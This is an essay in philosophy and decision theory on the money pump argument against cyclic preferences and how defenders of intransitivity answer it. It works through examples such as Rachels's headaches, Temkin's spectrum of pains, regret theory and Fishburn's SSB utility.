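# Defenders of Rational Intransitive Preferences and Their Answers to the Money Pump

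## What is the money pump argument, and what does it assume?

The money pump is an argument that a rational person's preferences cannot run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to the argument, she will pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with the option she started with. Her preferences violate transitivity, which many economists and decision theorists treat as the cornerstone of rational choice, as Fishburn (1991) observed in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*. Fishburn himself thought it could be reasonable to break this rule, a minority view shared by the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin and the economists Graham Loomes, Robert Sugden and Paul Anand.

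Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the money pump with a corrupt dean. A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean can also offer her B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because A brings more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the larger difference in pay outweighs the difference in title. The dean, who knows her preferences, charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then offer her C again.

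The story is adapted from one by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. (The name "money pump" came ten years later.) In their version, a "Mr. S." pays a department head $25 to move from C to B, then $25 more to move from B to A. The story ends when the head calls him back to propose C again. It was only an illustration. Their main argument was that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and that Mr. S. has no such option because, whichever job he takes, he prefers one of the other two. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free, although that is what "money pump" now means.

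### Preference, cycles and what is better

Here, preferring A to B means ranking A strictly above B. Preferences are transitive if, whenever a person prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A cycle is a violation of transitivity in which the chain of preferences leads back to the first option, as the candidate's does.

Intransitive preferences don't always form a cycle. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C, yet be indifferent between A and C or unable to compare them. The dean's scheme then stops because she doesn't want to pay for one of the swaps. Gustafsson has designed a separate money pump for such people. The defenders discussed here mostly defend full cycles, which are harder to defend and easier to exploit.

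Cyclic preferences can come from consistently applying a sensible rule. Gustafsson traces one such rule to a 1954 example, in which a person judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever wins on at least two. Someone using this rule to choose between three flats might rank them, from best to worst, A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on light; and C, A, B on the journey to work. They would then prefer A to B for its rent and journey, B to C for its rent and light, and C to A for its light and journey, which completes the cycle.

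The money pump argument concerns what a person prefers. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin challenges a principle about what is better, whatever anyone prefers: whenever A is better overall than B, and B is better overall than C, A must also be better overall than C. Rachels also writes about "better than", while Fishburn, Loomes and Sugden, and Anand write about preference.

The difference matters because a dean can exploit only what people are willing to trade, so nobody loses $60 over a fact about value until someone acts on it. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield explains how the money pump argument would extend to betterness. On a simple picture of practical reason, a rational person first judges which outcomes are better and then, other things being equal, tries to bring them about. If betterness runs in a circle, reason might require her to accept all the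 dean's swaps. Accepting them all is plainly irrational, so betterness cannot run in a circle.

Using the money pump to argue that "better than" is transitive requires assuming that a rational person's preferences always match her judgments of what is better. A philosopher who rejects this assumption can grant that cyclic preferences are irrational and still hold that "better than" can be cyclic. Rejecting it is odd, but not contradictory.

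### Five assumptions

Against cyclic preferences themselves, the standard argument has five steps, and a defender can dispute any one of them while granting the rest.

1. She will pay something for each improvement. Call A with a small sum of money taken away "A-minus". If she prefers A to B, there should be some sum, perhaps tiny, for which she still prefers A-minus to B. Without this she could escape the dean by never wanting a swap enough to pay for it. The payment does not have to be money, as Gustafsson points out, since a person who cares nothing for money loses nothing by giving it away; any loss she minds will do. In the version told by Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, an ice-cream seller lets the customer name her own price so long as it is above zero, which makes this step hard to refuse. A preference might still be worth less than the smallest coin. Gustafsson's remedy is to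 charge her a small chance of losing the coin.

2. She takes each offer as if it were the only one. She compares the contract in her hand with the one on the desk and does not ask what the dean will propose next. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice. Looking at the whole set of possible plans does not rescue her by itself. She might settle on B as an acceptable place to end up and make the two swaps that lead there, only to find A-minus on offer and take that as well. What she lacks is a prediction of her own later behaviour.

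3. Her pairwise preferences settle her choice even when all three options are in play. A pairwise preference is what she prefers when only two options are available, and preferences can shift with the menu. Suppose she would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Gustafsson discusses this case and replies that "home" is really two options here, one with cowardice and one without. If so, the circle was never there. If not, someone still has to say what she prefers when home, Rome and the mountains are all open to her, and the three pairwise answers do not obviously tell us.

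4. Her preferences stay fixed. A candidate who changes her mind between swaps may lose money, but she need never have had a cycle at any one moment. Davidson and colleagues accepted this: they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices. The assumption looks harmless all the same. The question is whether a reasonable person can hold cyclic preferences steadily, so, as Dougherty notes, it is fair to test the argument on someone who does.

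5. Being exploitable in this way shows the preferences to be irrational. Gustafsson splits this step in two. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. And if a set of preferences would force someone into an irrational act in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, even for a person who will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson's reason is that whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of her circumstances. So it is no reply that money pumps are rare. The argument was never that cyclic preferences are expensive in practice.

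The main argument of 1955, like the money pump, depends on the step from pairs to triples. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the sequence of trades was a distraction. If the department head offers all three jobs at once, he argued, Mr. S. must pick one while preferring another to it, which is irrational whether or not any money changes hands. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replied that this works only if preferences between pairs imply a matching pattern over the set of three. Otherwise we cannot conclude that Mr. S., looking at all three jobs, prefers another to the one he takes.

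Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, went further and denied that a single choice could display a cycle at all. If Mr. S. chooses once, the job he chooses is the one he most prefers, and a cycle can appear only across several choices made at different times. This reply depends on the theory of revealed preference, on which a person's choices determine their preferences, and Piper attributes that theory to Davidson and colleagues (1955). But Davidson and colleagues thought it more plausible to treat preference as a lasting disposition, distinct from the particular choices that are evidence for it. On that reading, Mr. S. can have all three preferences while making one choice, or none. Levy's objection does not depend on revealed preference, and it is the one that later defenders of cycles can use.

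### What foresight does to the standard pump

The word "knowingly" in the fifth step creates a problem for the second step. If the dean knows what offers are coming and the candidate does not, her loss may show only that he was better informed. Gustafsson insists that she must know the whole set-up in advance for the argument to count against her preferences. But if she knows which offers are coming, she has no reason to treat each one as the only offer.

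Suppose the dean announces his schedule. She starts with A. He will offer her C for A. If she accepts, he will offer B for C, and if she accepts that, A-minus for B. If she refuses an offer, the trading stops and she keeps what she has. For simplicity, only the last swap costs money. As before, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She also prefers A-minus to B, and C to A-minus.

She can plan by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and treating it as settled when making the earlier ones. At the third offer she would trade B for A-minus, because she prefers A-minus. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore mean ending up with A-minus, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between ending up with C and keeping A. She prefers C, so she trades once and stops.

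The dean gains nothing from this. If we restore his $20 charges, and they are small enough not to change her preferences, the same reasoning applies. She pays $20 once, for a contract she prefers to keeping both A and the $20, and she never pays for something she could have kept.

Philosophers often describe the foresight reply a little differently. Dougherty's customer foresees that accepting the first trade will lead to the loss of all her money, so she refuses to trade at all. Dougherty quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote that such a person need not act as if she "wore blinders". Both forms of the reply stop the standard pump, but in the dean's three-offer version she doesn't need to refuse every trade. She would need to only if the later trades had to follow from the first, and her own preferences would lead her to turn down the second.

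Foresight lets the planner keep her money, but it doesn't answer the older objection from Davidson and colleagues that she must choose something to which she prefers another option. She ends with C, although she prefers B to C and could have had B with one more swap. She turned B down only because she could see what she would do once she had it. If her pairwise preferences still hold when all three contracts are in play, the objection applies to her choice of C, and she still has to explain how she can choose well among the three.

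Later authors designed money pumps to exploit people who plan ahead, including an upfront money pump in which the victim pays at the first step.

The defenders object at different points. Rachels, in a passage that Handfield quotes, denies that a rational person always prefers what is better and acts on that preference no matter what. Temkin disputes the fifth step, and with it the second, because he thinks the pump shows at most that it can be irrational to keep intransitive preferences and also act on them repeatedly. Fishburn disputes the third with a theory called SSB utility, which assigns a number to each pair of options instead of to each option and so leaves open how to choose among three. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, also dispute the third, arguing that someone whose pairwise choices form a cycle can choose from a larger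 set without trading herself into bankruptcy. Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, disputes the fifth step's inference from what might happen to a person with intransitive preferences to the conclusion that rationality requires transitive ones.

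## Why do Rachels and Temkin think "better than" can go in a circle, and how do they answer the pump?

Rachels and Temkin reach their view through examples in which a pain repeatedly gets a little milder and much longer. Temkin calls this a spectrum argument. Each case in the chain is worse than the one before, but the last is not worse than the first. Temkin credits Rachels with making the first such argument against transitivity, in 1993.

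### Nine headaches

Rachels describes nine headaches, J to R. J is an excruciating migraine that lasts 5 minutes. Each later headache lasts longer than the one before it but hurts somewhat less. K lasts 10 minutes, L 20 minutes, M 40 minutes, N 90 minutes, O 3 hours, P 6 hours, Q 12 hours and R a whole day. R's pain is mild, at each moment only slightly worse than being unconscious.

Rachels argues that each step makes things worse because the pain lasts at least twice as long and eases only somewhat. Even the step to R does, because R's pain is still bad, so having more of it counts against R. Yet R's day of mild pain does not seem worse than J's five minutes of agony. Rachels asked people who had suffered severe migraines, and most preferred the day. If "worse than" were transitive, eight steps for the worse would make R worse than J.

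Rachels wants the comparison to concern pain alone, so he removes other reasons for choosing the short headache. Choosing J doesn't return anyone to normal life sooner, because the rest of the day passes in unconsciousness or something no better. The person with the long headache also doesn't dread the hours still to come, unless some pleasure makes up for the dread.

His evidence from migraine sufferers is informal. The series is also weak because it goes from agony to almost no pain in only eight steps, so each step must reduce the intensity considerably, which makes it less obvious that doubling the duration outweighs the reduction. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, mentions that the philosopher Derek Parfit doubted whether anyone would even be tempted to rank a similar series of twelve headaches in a circle.

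Rachels's longer series has smaller steps. It begins with A, one year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly milder pain. Each later step also multiplies the duration by 100 and makes the pain slightly milder, until Z, which is 10^50 years of pain barely worse than unconsciousness. Rachels strongly prefers Z to A.

A critic can try to show that Z must be worse than a year of agony by adding up the pain. Suppose a million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony, and suppose a long pain is exactly as bad as its parts added together. A year contains roughly ten million stretches of three seconds, so 10^13 years of mild pain would be worse than a year of agony, and Z is far longer than that. Rachels accepts something close to the second assumption. He thinks the reasons why a long pain is bad are just the reasons why its parts are bad. He therefore has to deny the first.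 He admits that he finds the comparison between a million years of mild pain and three seconds of agony too hard to judge directly, and he rejects the claim only because it conflicts with two others that he finds better supported.

He considers the longer series his weaker case. He thinks the best objection to it is that nobody can imagine how much badness builds up over 10^50 years, so our feeling that Z is not worse than A is weak evidence. He disagrees but says he has no argument to offer. The shorter series avoids this objection because anyone can imagine a headache that lasts a day.

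Some philosophers would dismiss both examples because they think "better than" is transitive by definition. Rachels suspects they believe this because they picture value as a line, with better things further to the right. He compares this to the old picture of time as a line, on which any two events either are or are not simultaneous. Einstein rejected that picture, and Rachels thinks that if our concept of value has a line built into it, we should revise that concept too. In his view, the only support for transitivity is the large number of cases in which it holds, and a good enough counterexample can outweigh them.

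### Torture and mosquito bites

Temkin asks his audiences whether it is better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to compare two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which a pill afterwards wipes from memory. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second, however long the lives last.

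The answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. We can make the pain in the life with torture slightly milder but several times longer, and by the answer about similar pains, the new life is worse. We can repeat this change until the pain is no more intense than one extra mosquito bite a month and lasts for most of the life. Each change makes the life worse, so transitivity implies that the life with torture is better than the life with the extra monthly bite, which most people find absurd.

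Temkin explains the conflict by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, so in principle we could give each outcome a score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so "better than" must be transitive.

On the essentially comparative view, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. When we compare torture with a slightly milder but much longer pain, we roughly multiply intensity by duration and judge the torture better. When we compare it with an extra mosquito bite a month, we don't multiply, because torture devastates part of a life and the bites barely affect it. The torture therefore has no single score that we can use in both comparisons. A can be better than B, and B better than C, while A is not better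 than C, because different factors matter when we compare A with C.

The philosopher Oscar Horta objected that these two ways of judging contradict each other. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) answered that they apply to different comparisons, one to pains that are close in intensity and the other to pains that are far apart. The resulting judgments conflict only if we assume that "better than" is transitive.

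Even if goodness is comparative, it might not be intransitive. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, gives the example of a meal whose value depends partly on what other meals were possible. A defender of transitivity could say that once we fix the alternatives, each outcome has one value relative to them, and ranking outcomes by those values produces no circle. Pummer doubts the pain cases work this way, because a year of agony seems better than a hundred years of slightly milder pain whether those are the only two options or two out of twenty-six. If he is right, the circle remains when all the options are available together.

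The answers might also come from a mental shortcut. Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, explains the circle partly by similarity-based decision-making, where people tend to disregard a respect in which two options are nearly alike. They disregard intensity when comparing neighbouring pains and decide by duration, but the difference in intensity between torture and mosquito bites is too large to disregard. This shortcut would produce the answers Temkin gets even if "better than" were transitive, so his audiences' agreement cannot settle whether it is.

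Temkin claimed for many years that transitivity fails, but he now writes that "my earlier claims were too strong, and hence misleading". He says he has a series of impossibility arguments, each a set of attractive principles that cannot all be true. In the torture case, these are transitivity, the principle about similar pains and the principle about very different ones. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who decides to let one drop and then cannot bear to lose it. He takes rejecting transitivity seriously as an option, but he thinks every option has major drawbacks.

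In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield would give up the principle about similar pains. He imagines a man choosing along a spectrum of twelve experiences, from a month of torture to many years of a mosquito bite. The man usually prefers the shorter, sharper pain, but he cannot rank several years of bad flu against a longer period of migraine, and adding a small bonus to either one does not make him prefer it. If the spectrum has at least two such gaps, the remaining rankings no longer form a circle. One gap would not be enough, because the other rankings and transitivity would together determine how that pair ranks. Handfield admits that he cannot say where the gaps must fall. They are also harder to believe in when the steps are very fine, since each step then trades a tiny relief for a much longer pain.

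### Rachels's reply to the pump

The headache example shows at most that R is not worse than J, which is not enough to make "better than" go in a circle. In answering the money pump, Rachels defends a stronger claim that he also believes: for some X, Y and Z, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. His critic expects a rational person who knows this to pay for each trade around the circle.

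Rachels replies that these facts about pairs do not settle what the agent should prefer when all three options are available. She would prefer X to Y if only those two were relevant, and likewise Y to Z and Z to X. But when all three are available, she does not hold all three preferences, because she would lose money if she did. The third option changes what she should prefer in at least one of the pairs. If she starts with X, she may refuse to swap it for Z while knowing that Z is better. Rachels accepts that a rational person therefore "will not always prefer what is better".

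She must still choose among the three, and Rachels considers two cases. In the first, something about the options gives her a reason to aim at one of them. For example, she may have a special reason to avoid an option whose pains are much greater than those in another available option. If such reasons favour Y, she may pay to swap X for Z and then Z for Y, but she stops there, having paid for an option she was aiming at and did not have before. In the second case, nothing about the options favours aiming at any of them. All the choices are then equally wise, though the options are not equally good, and she keeps whatever she started with rather than pay even a quarter for something better.

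The reply stops the pump by weakening the link between what is better and what there is reason to choose. In a published version of the reply, which Pummer quotes, Rachels denies that "it is always wise to give up something to get something better". Pummer thinks the link is too important to give up. On his view, if A is better than B and other things are equal, there is more reason to bring about A. Temkin cannot easily give up the link either, because by calling one outcome better than another, he means that there is most reason, from an impartial point of view, to rank it as more desirable.

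Pummer suggests a different answer in response to the philosopher Michael Huemer's version of the pump. Huemer argues that if "better than" ran in a circle, each swap would be rational whatever the person had done before, so making the whole series of swaps would be rational too. Pummer denies that this follows, because it would be foolish to press a button that made all the swaps at once, even if each would be a good deal on its own. He is right that each swap can be rational and the whole series foolish without contradiction. But the dean offers his swaps one at a time, and the candidate can't tell from Pummer's answer which one to refuse.

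Pummer also argues that losing money because of a belief is no evidence that the belief is false. If believing in determinism made someone depressed, they would have a practical reason not to believe it, but determinism could still be true. Likewise, the pump might give people a practical reason not to believe that "better than" can go in a circle without showing that it can't. This argument helps Rachels and Temkin, who write about betterness, but not those who defend cyclic preferences as rational.

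### Temkin's reply and the planner with no best option

Temkin argues that the pump's victim follows a poor rule. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* reports his argument that the pump works on someone who takes whichever option is best at each moment. A person who followed that rule would never accept a short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain, and so would presumably never quit smoking, start exercising or study hard. Pummer reads Temkin as also recommending that someone who foresees a pump commit herself in advance to choices that keep her out of it.

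Having rejected a bad rule, Temkin needs a better one. Handfield considers the obvious candidate, which is to look at every possible outcome and aim for one that no other is better than. When "better than" goes in a circle, no such outcome exists. The month of torture is worse than the mosquito bite, but the mosquito bite is worse than the bee sting, and so on back to the torture. A planner who finds no best option might conclude that all choices are equally rational, pick at random and end up with the torture.

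No money changes hands in this example, and the planner chooses only once, so neither Temkin's point that it is irrational to keep acting on such preferences nor a wish to avoid going broke helps here. Handfield's own account handles the case better, because the man with gaps in his ranking has some options that nothing beats, and torture is not one of them.

Rachels has an answer that Handfield does not discuss. His special reason to avoid much greater pains rules out the torture, since milder options are available. Rachels needs this reason to affect what the planner chooses without changing how the options rank, but it is hard to see why it would. If the severity of torture is enough to exclude it from the full list, a critic can ask why it isn't also enough to make torture worse than the slightly milder pain next to it.

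A person can also lack a best option when "better than" is transitive. Pummer describes an offer from the devil, who will grant any finite number of years in heaven that a person writes down. Whatever number she writes, a larger one would have been better, but it would still be foolish to write "one". So the lack of a best option does not by itself make every choice equally sensible. The devil's offer differs from a circle, though, because a larger number is always better, whereas moving from each option to a better one in a circle eventually leads back to the start.

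In *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, Horta argues that there are several ways to decide which option in a whole spectrum is best, and that none of them depends on whether "better than" is transitive. If so, someone who thinks "better than" can go in a circle can use them too, which weakens Handfield's objection. But giving up transitivity then doesn't help anyone choose, and Horta concludes that the spectrum cases threaten transitivity less than they seem to.

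Temkin had already largely agreed that giving up transitivity would not help people choose from a spectrum. He replied that this does not make transitivity true, and that it would be worth knowing if some questions about what to do had no answer of the kind we want. He compared the problem to the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother can save either of her children but not both. Some philosophers think that she has compelling reasons to save each child and acts wrongly whichever she saves. They do not conclude that it makes no difference what she does, because she still has strong reason not to let both children die. Similarly, the planner might have strong reason to avoid torture even though every option is worse than some other option. Temkin uses the comparison to suggest that people could still have reasons for their choices if transitivity were false, but he does not give a rule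 for choosing.

### Circles without trades

Huemer has another objection, the dominance argument, which involves no trades. Pummer applies it to Rachels's published series of twelve headaches, which last from five minutes to a week. We can number them 1 to 12 and suppose that each is better than the next and that 12 is better than 1. We can then compare the odd-numbered headaches as a group with the even-numbered ones. Headache 1 is better than 2, 3 is better than 4, and so on up to 11 and 12, so the odd-numbered group should be better. But 12 is better than 1, 2 is better than 3, and so on up to 10 and 11, so the even-numbered group should be better. Each group would then be better than the other. Temkin cannot accept this, because he agrees that if A is better than B, B is not better than A.

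The argument relies on the principle that if each member of one group is better than its partner in the other, the first group is better as a whole. The principle applies only when the members do not affect one another's value, a condition that plausibly holds if each headache belongs to a different person. Pummer replies that the principle is convincing only if goodness comes in amounts on a single scale, so that larger amounts add up to a larger total. The spectrum cases are a reason to doubt that goodness works this way. Goodrich (2016), in *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than*, also concludes that people who reject transitivity have a plausible response to Huemer.

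However, denying the principle creates a problem. Suppose six people have headaches 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Each person then gets the next headache in the series, which is worse, and then the next one after that, with headache 1 following headache 12. Everyone's headache has got worse twice, yet the group has the same six headaches it started with, distributed differently. Unless it matters who has which headache, someone who believes in the circle must deny that making things worse for everyone always makes the outcome worse.

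In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) adds the same three years of ecstasy to every life in a pain spectrum. The first life, which includes a year of agony, is then neutral overall, and some of the later ones are bad. If each life is worse than the one before, the last must be bad too. Anyone who completes the circle by ranking the last life above the first therefore has to say that a life that is not bad is worse than a bad one.

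## How do Fishburn's theory and regret theory allow cycles, and how does such a person choose?

Rachels and Temkin argue from examples about pain, while Fishburn gave formulas for preference, as did Loomes and Sugden. We can use these formulas to calculate when a person's preferences will form a cycle, and then ask what she could sensibly choose from the options in it.

### A cycle from regret

Loomes and Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982, as did the decision theorist David Bell. According to this theory, people compare what an option gives them with what they would have got from the option they rejected. They do this separately for each way the world might turn out, or "state". Suppose there are three equally likely states, and three acts with these payoffs:

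| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose also that a person scores each state by squaring the difference between the two payoffs, with a plus sign if the first act pays more and a minus sign if it pays less. When she compares A with B, she scores −1 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and +4 in state 3. The average is (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3, so she prefers A to B. The same calculation gives 2/3 for B over C and for C over A, which completes the cycle.

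All three acts offer a one-in-three chance each of 1, 2 and 3, so someone who cared only about prizes and odds would be indifferent between them. This person has preferences among them because she also compares the prizes they would give in each case. She prefers A to B because A usually gives a slightly smaller prize but sometimes a much larger one, and she would rather risk two small regrets than one large one.

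Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, sets out the general formula. A function Φ(x, y) gives the net advantage of getting x when the rejected act would have paid y. It rises with x, and it changes sign when the payoffs trade places, so Φ(y, x) = −Φ(x, y). If state k has probability p_k, and A and B pay a_k and b_k in that state, she prefers A to B when

Σ p_k Φ(a_k, b_k) > 0.

Expected utility theory is the special case in which Φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and it allows no cycles. The cycles come from regret aversion, the assumption that Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) whenever x > y > z. This means that a large difference counts for more than the two smaller differences that make it up. If differences are squared, for example, a difference of 2 counts for 4, while two differences of 1 count for only 2 in total. Each step of the cycle in the table scores [Φ(3, 1) − Φ(3, 2) − Φ(2, 1)]/3, which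 is positive for anyone who is regret-averse over these payoffs, so they will have the cycle whatever the exact shape of Φ.

A critic could say, as Gustafsson did about staying at home out of cowardice, that her preferences only appear to be cyclic. If regret is part of the outcome, then getting 1 when B would have paid 2 differs from getting 1 when C would have paid 3, so "A" is really two options. But even if the options are redescribed this way, someone who offers her the acts two at a time can still charge her for each swap.

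### Fishburn's numbers for pairs

Fishburn's theory applies to lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes without tying them to particular states. Ordinary utility theory gives each lottery p a number u(p). In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) instead gives each pair of lotteries a number φ(p, q), and a person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. The function φ is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each argument. For example, if p is a coin toss between r and s, then φ(p, q) is halfway between φ(r, q) and φ(s, q). The theory is called SSB utility, short for "skew-symmetric bilinear." Expected utility is again a special case, with φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q) (*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, 2015).

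In Fishburn's example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of a 6% pay rise to a 72% chance of an 8% rise, and the 72% chance of 8% to a 61% chance of 10%, because in each case the better odds matter more to her than two extra percentage points. But she might prefer the 61% chance of 10% to the 90% chance of 6%, because four extra points are worth the risk.

To fit this pattern, Fishburn lets the score for two rises depend only on the gap between them. Gaps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points score 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8. To compare two lotteries, we multiply the score for each possible pair of results by the chance of that pair. For the first comparison this gives

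(0.9 × 0.72 × −1.2) + (0.9 × 0.28 × 6) + (0.1 × 0.72 × −8) ≈ 0.16.

The other two steps score about 0.05 and 0.14. All three are positive, so the preferences form a cycle.

This calculation treats the two lotteries as independent, and *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) points out that SSB utility and regret theory then coincide. They differ when the same event determines the outcomes of both options. In the three-state table, A, B and C are the same lottery, so SSB utility makes the person indifferent between them, because φ(p, p) must be zero. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, removed this difference with a model that applies φ within each state and then averages over the states, as regret theory does.

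### Choosing from a circle

Fishburn thought that theorists dislike cycles partly because a cycle seems to leave no basis for choice. His solution is to let the person choose a lottery over the options. Suppose φ(A, B) = 1, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 3. Each option's chance should be proportional to the score between the other two, so the lottery gives A with chance 2/6, B with chance 3/6 and C with chance 1/6. We can check it against each option:

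- Against A, it scores (3/6 × −1) + (1/6 × 3) = 0.
- Against B, it scores (2/6 × 1) + (1/6 × −2) = 0.
- Against C, it scores (2/6 × −3) + (3/6 × 2) = 0.

Because φ is linear, the lottery also scores zero against every other mixture of the three, so nothing beats it.

By the minimax theorem of game theory, any finite set of options has an unbeaten lottery. Suppose two players each pick an option, and φ gives the amount one wins from the other. As in rock, paper, scissors, a player who always picks the same option can be beaten, but one who mixes the options in the right proportions cannot lose on average. Fishburn credits the mathematician Germain Kreweras with first showing, in 1961, that cyclic preferences can have such a solution. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves that a kind of artificial market for sharing out goods by lottery has an equilibrium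 whenever the participants have SSB preferences.

The lottery meets the demand that Davidson and colleagues made in 1955, that a rational person choose something to which she prefers no other option. But after the draw, she will prefer another option to the one she got. Her preference for C over A is the strongest of the three, so if she draws A, she would pay to swap it for C. If she draws B, she would want A, and if she draws C, she would want B. Fishburn calls the lottery the best choice "ex ante", meaning before the draw, and the theorem shows only that. Running the lottery again would leave her in the same position.

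To keep A, she would have to treat the lottery she has already run as a reason to keep it. That conflicts with separability, the principle that the rational choice now depends only on the outcomes she can still reach.

A smaller difficulty is that a score of zero means indifference, so she does not prefer the lottery to taking A, B or C outright. Her preferences allow her to choose it but give her no positive reason to.

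### What Loomes and Sugden's reply rules out

Loomes and Sugden (1987) extended regret theory to choices among more than two acts. They concluded that someone whose pairwise preferences form a cycle will neither go bankrupt nor go round the cycle forever. Like Rachels, they appeal to the full set of options. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) gave axioms for choices among any number of acts. These axioms allow menu dependence, meaning that a person's preference between two acts can depend on the set she is choosing from.

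In the three-state example, a rule of this kind should produce a tie. If we move every payoff in the table one state to the left, with the first going to the end, A's row becomes B's, B's becomes C's and C's becomes A's. The states are equally likely, so a rule that depends only on payoffs and probabilities gives no reason to favour one act over another. Someone who holds A and regards all three acts as available therefore has no reason to pay for a swap. She can still prefer C to A when only those two are available.

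But a guarantee against bankruptcy doesn't protect someone from a money pump, because on Gustafsson's definition one needless payment is enough. A job candidate who pays the dean $60 to get back her own contract has been pumped, even if she then refuses to deal with him again and so avoids both bankruptcy and an endless cycle.

The tie offers better protection, since it removes the motive for even one swap, but this protection depends on which options she regards as available. When the dean offers her C for A, she can refuse if she regards B as available, but if she regards only A and C as available, her pairwise preference applies and she pays. Humphrey notes a simpler defence, that a person with cyclic preferences would recognise an attempt to pump her and avoid it. Robin Cubitt and Sugden later proved in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can be invulnerable to pumps without meeting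 any of the standard consistency conditions.

### What Fishburn defends and what he only models

In a section on preference cycles and money pumps in his 1988 book, Fishburn concedes that "it is indeed irrational to be a money pump", but he finds it hard to imagine a sensible person playing along once she understands the game, even if her preferences are cyclic. He also objects that the pump involves strategy and deception, which go beyond the basic problem of choosing among options. This objection is fair against a dean who hides his next offer, but it has less force against one who announces his whole schedule, as Gustafsson's version of the argument requires. Fishburn's other reply is the unbeaten lottery, and he thinks that people who see no way to choose from a cycle may lack imagination.

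He goes further than saying that people with cyclic preferences can protect themselves, writing that transitivity is no longer "a tenet of the normative creed". In his 1991 survey, Fishburn contrasts theorists who blame intransitive choices on sloppiness or bad experiments with others who see in them "potential truths of reasoned comparisons".

Yet his theory can represent many more cycles than he calls reasonable, because φ can take any values on pairs of outcomes as long as swapping the two outcomes reverses its sign. He says the cycle over pay rises "does not seem unreasonable". He is more selective about preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. He informally asked several groups about a 90% chance of $30 and a 30% chance of $100. Most preferred the first, but they priced it at about $25 and the second at about $27. Someone with those answers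 prefers the likely $30 to the unlikely $100, the unlikely $100 to a sure $26, and the sure $26 to the likely $30.

Fishburn sees nothing unreasonable in this. But he would object if she priced the second gamble at $30 or more. She would then be unwilling to give it up for less than $30, which is the most the first gamble can pay, so she should not prefer the first gamble to it. SSB utility alone allows this pattern, but Fishburn excludes it by adding the condition that φ never falls when the first outcome gets better. So he does not accept every cycle that SSB utility can describe.

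### Do people choose this way?

Fishburn describes a 1954 experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students' choices formed a cycle, all in the direction that the two-out-of-three rule from the flats example predicts. Random answers would have produced about eight cycles in each direction.

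Tests of regret theory began with preference reversals. Many psychologists had attributed these to people thinking differently when they set prices than when they choose. In *Preference Reversal*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989) asked people only to choose, and the same pattern appeared, as regret theory predicts.

Further experiments used sets of three gambles on a numbered ticket. In one set from a study by Starmer and Sugden, which Humphrey reanalyses, one gamble paid £18 on tickets 1 to 30, another paid £8 on tickets 1 to 60, and the last paid £4 on all 100. A regret-averse person can cycle here only by choosing £8 over £18, £4 over £8, and £18 over £4. The opposite cycle would require the three scores for these choices to all be negative, but regret aversion makes their sum positive. Starmer and Sugden found the predicted cycle in 12.2% of people and the opposite one in 2.2%.

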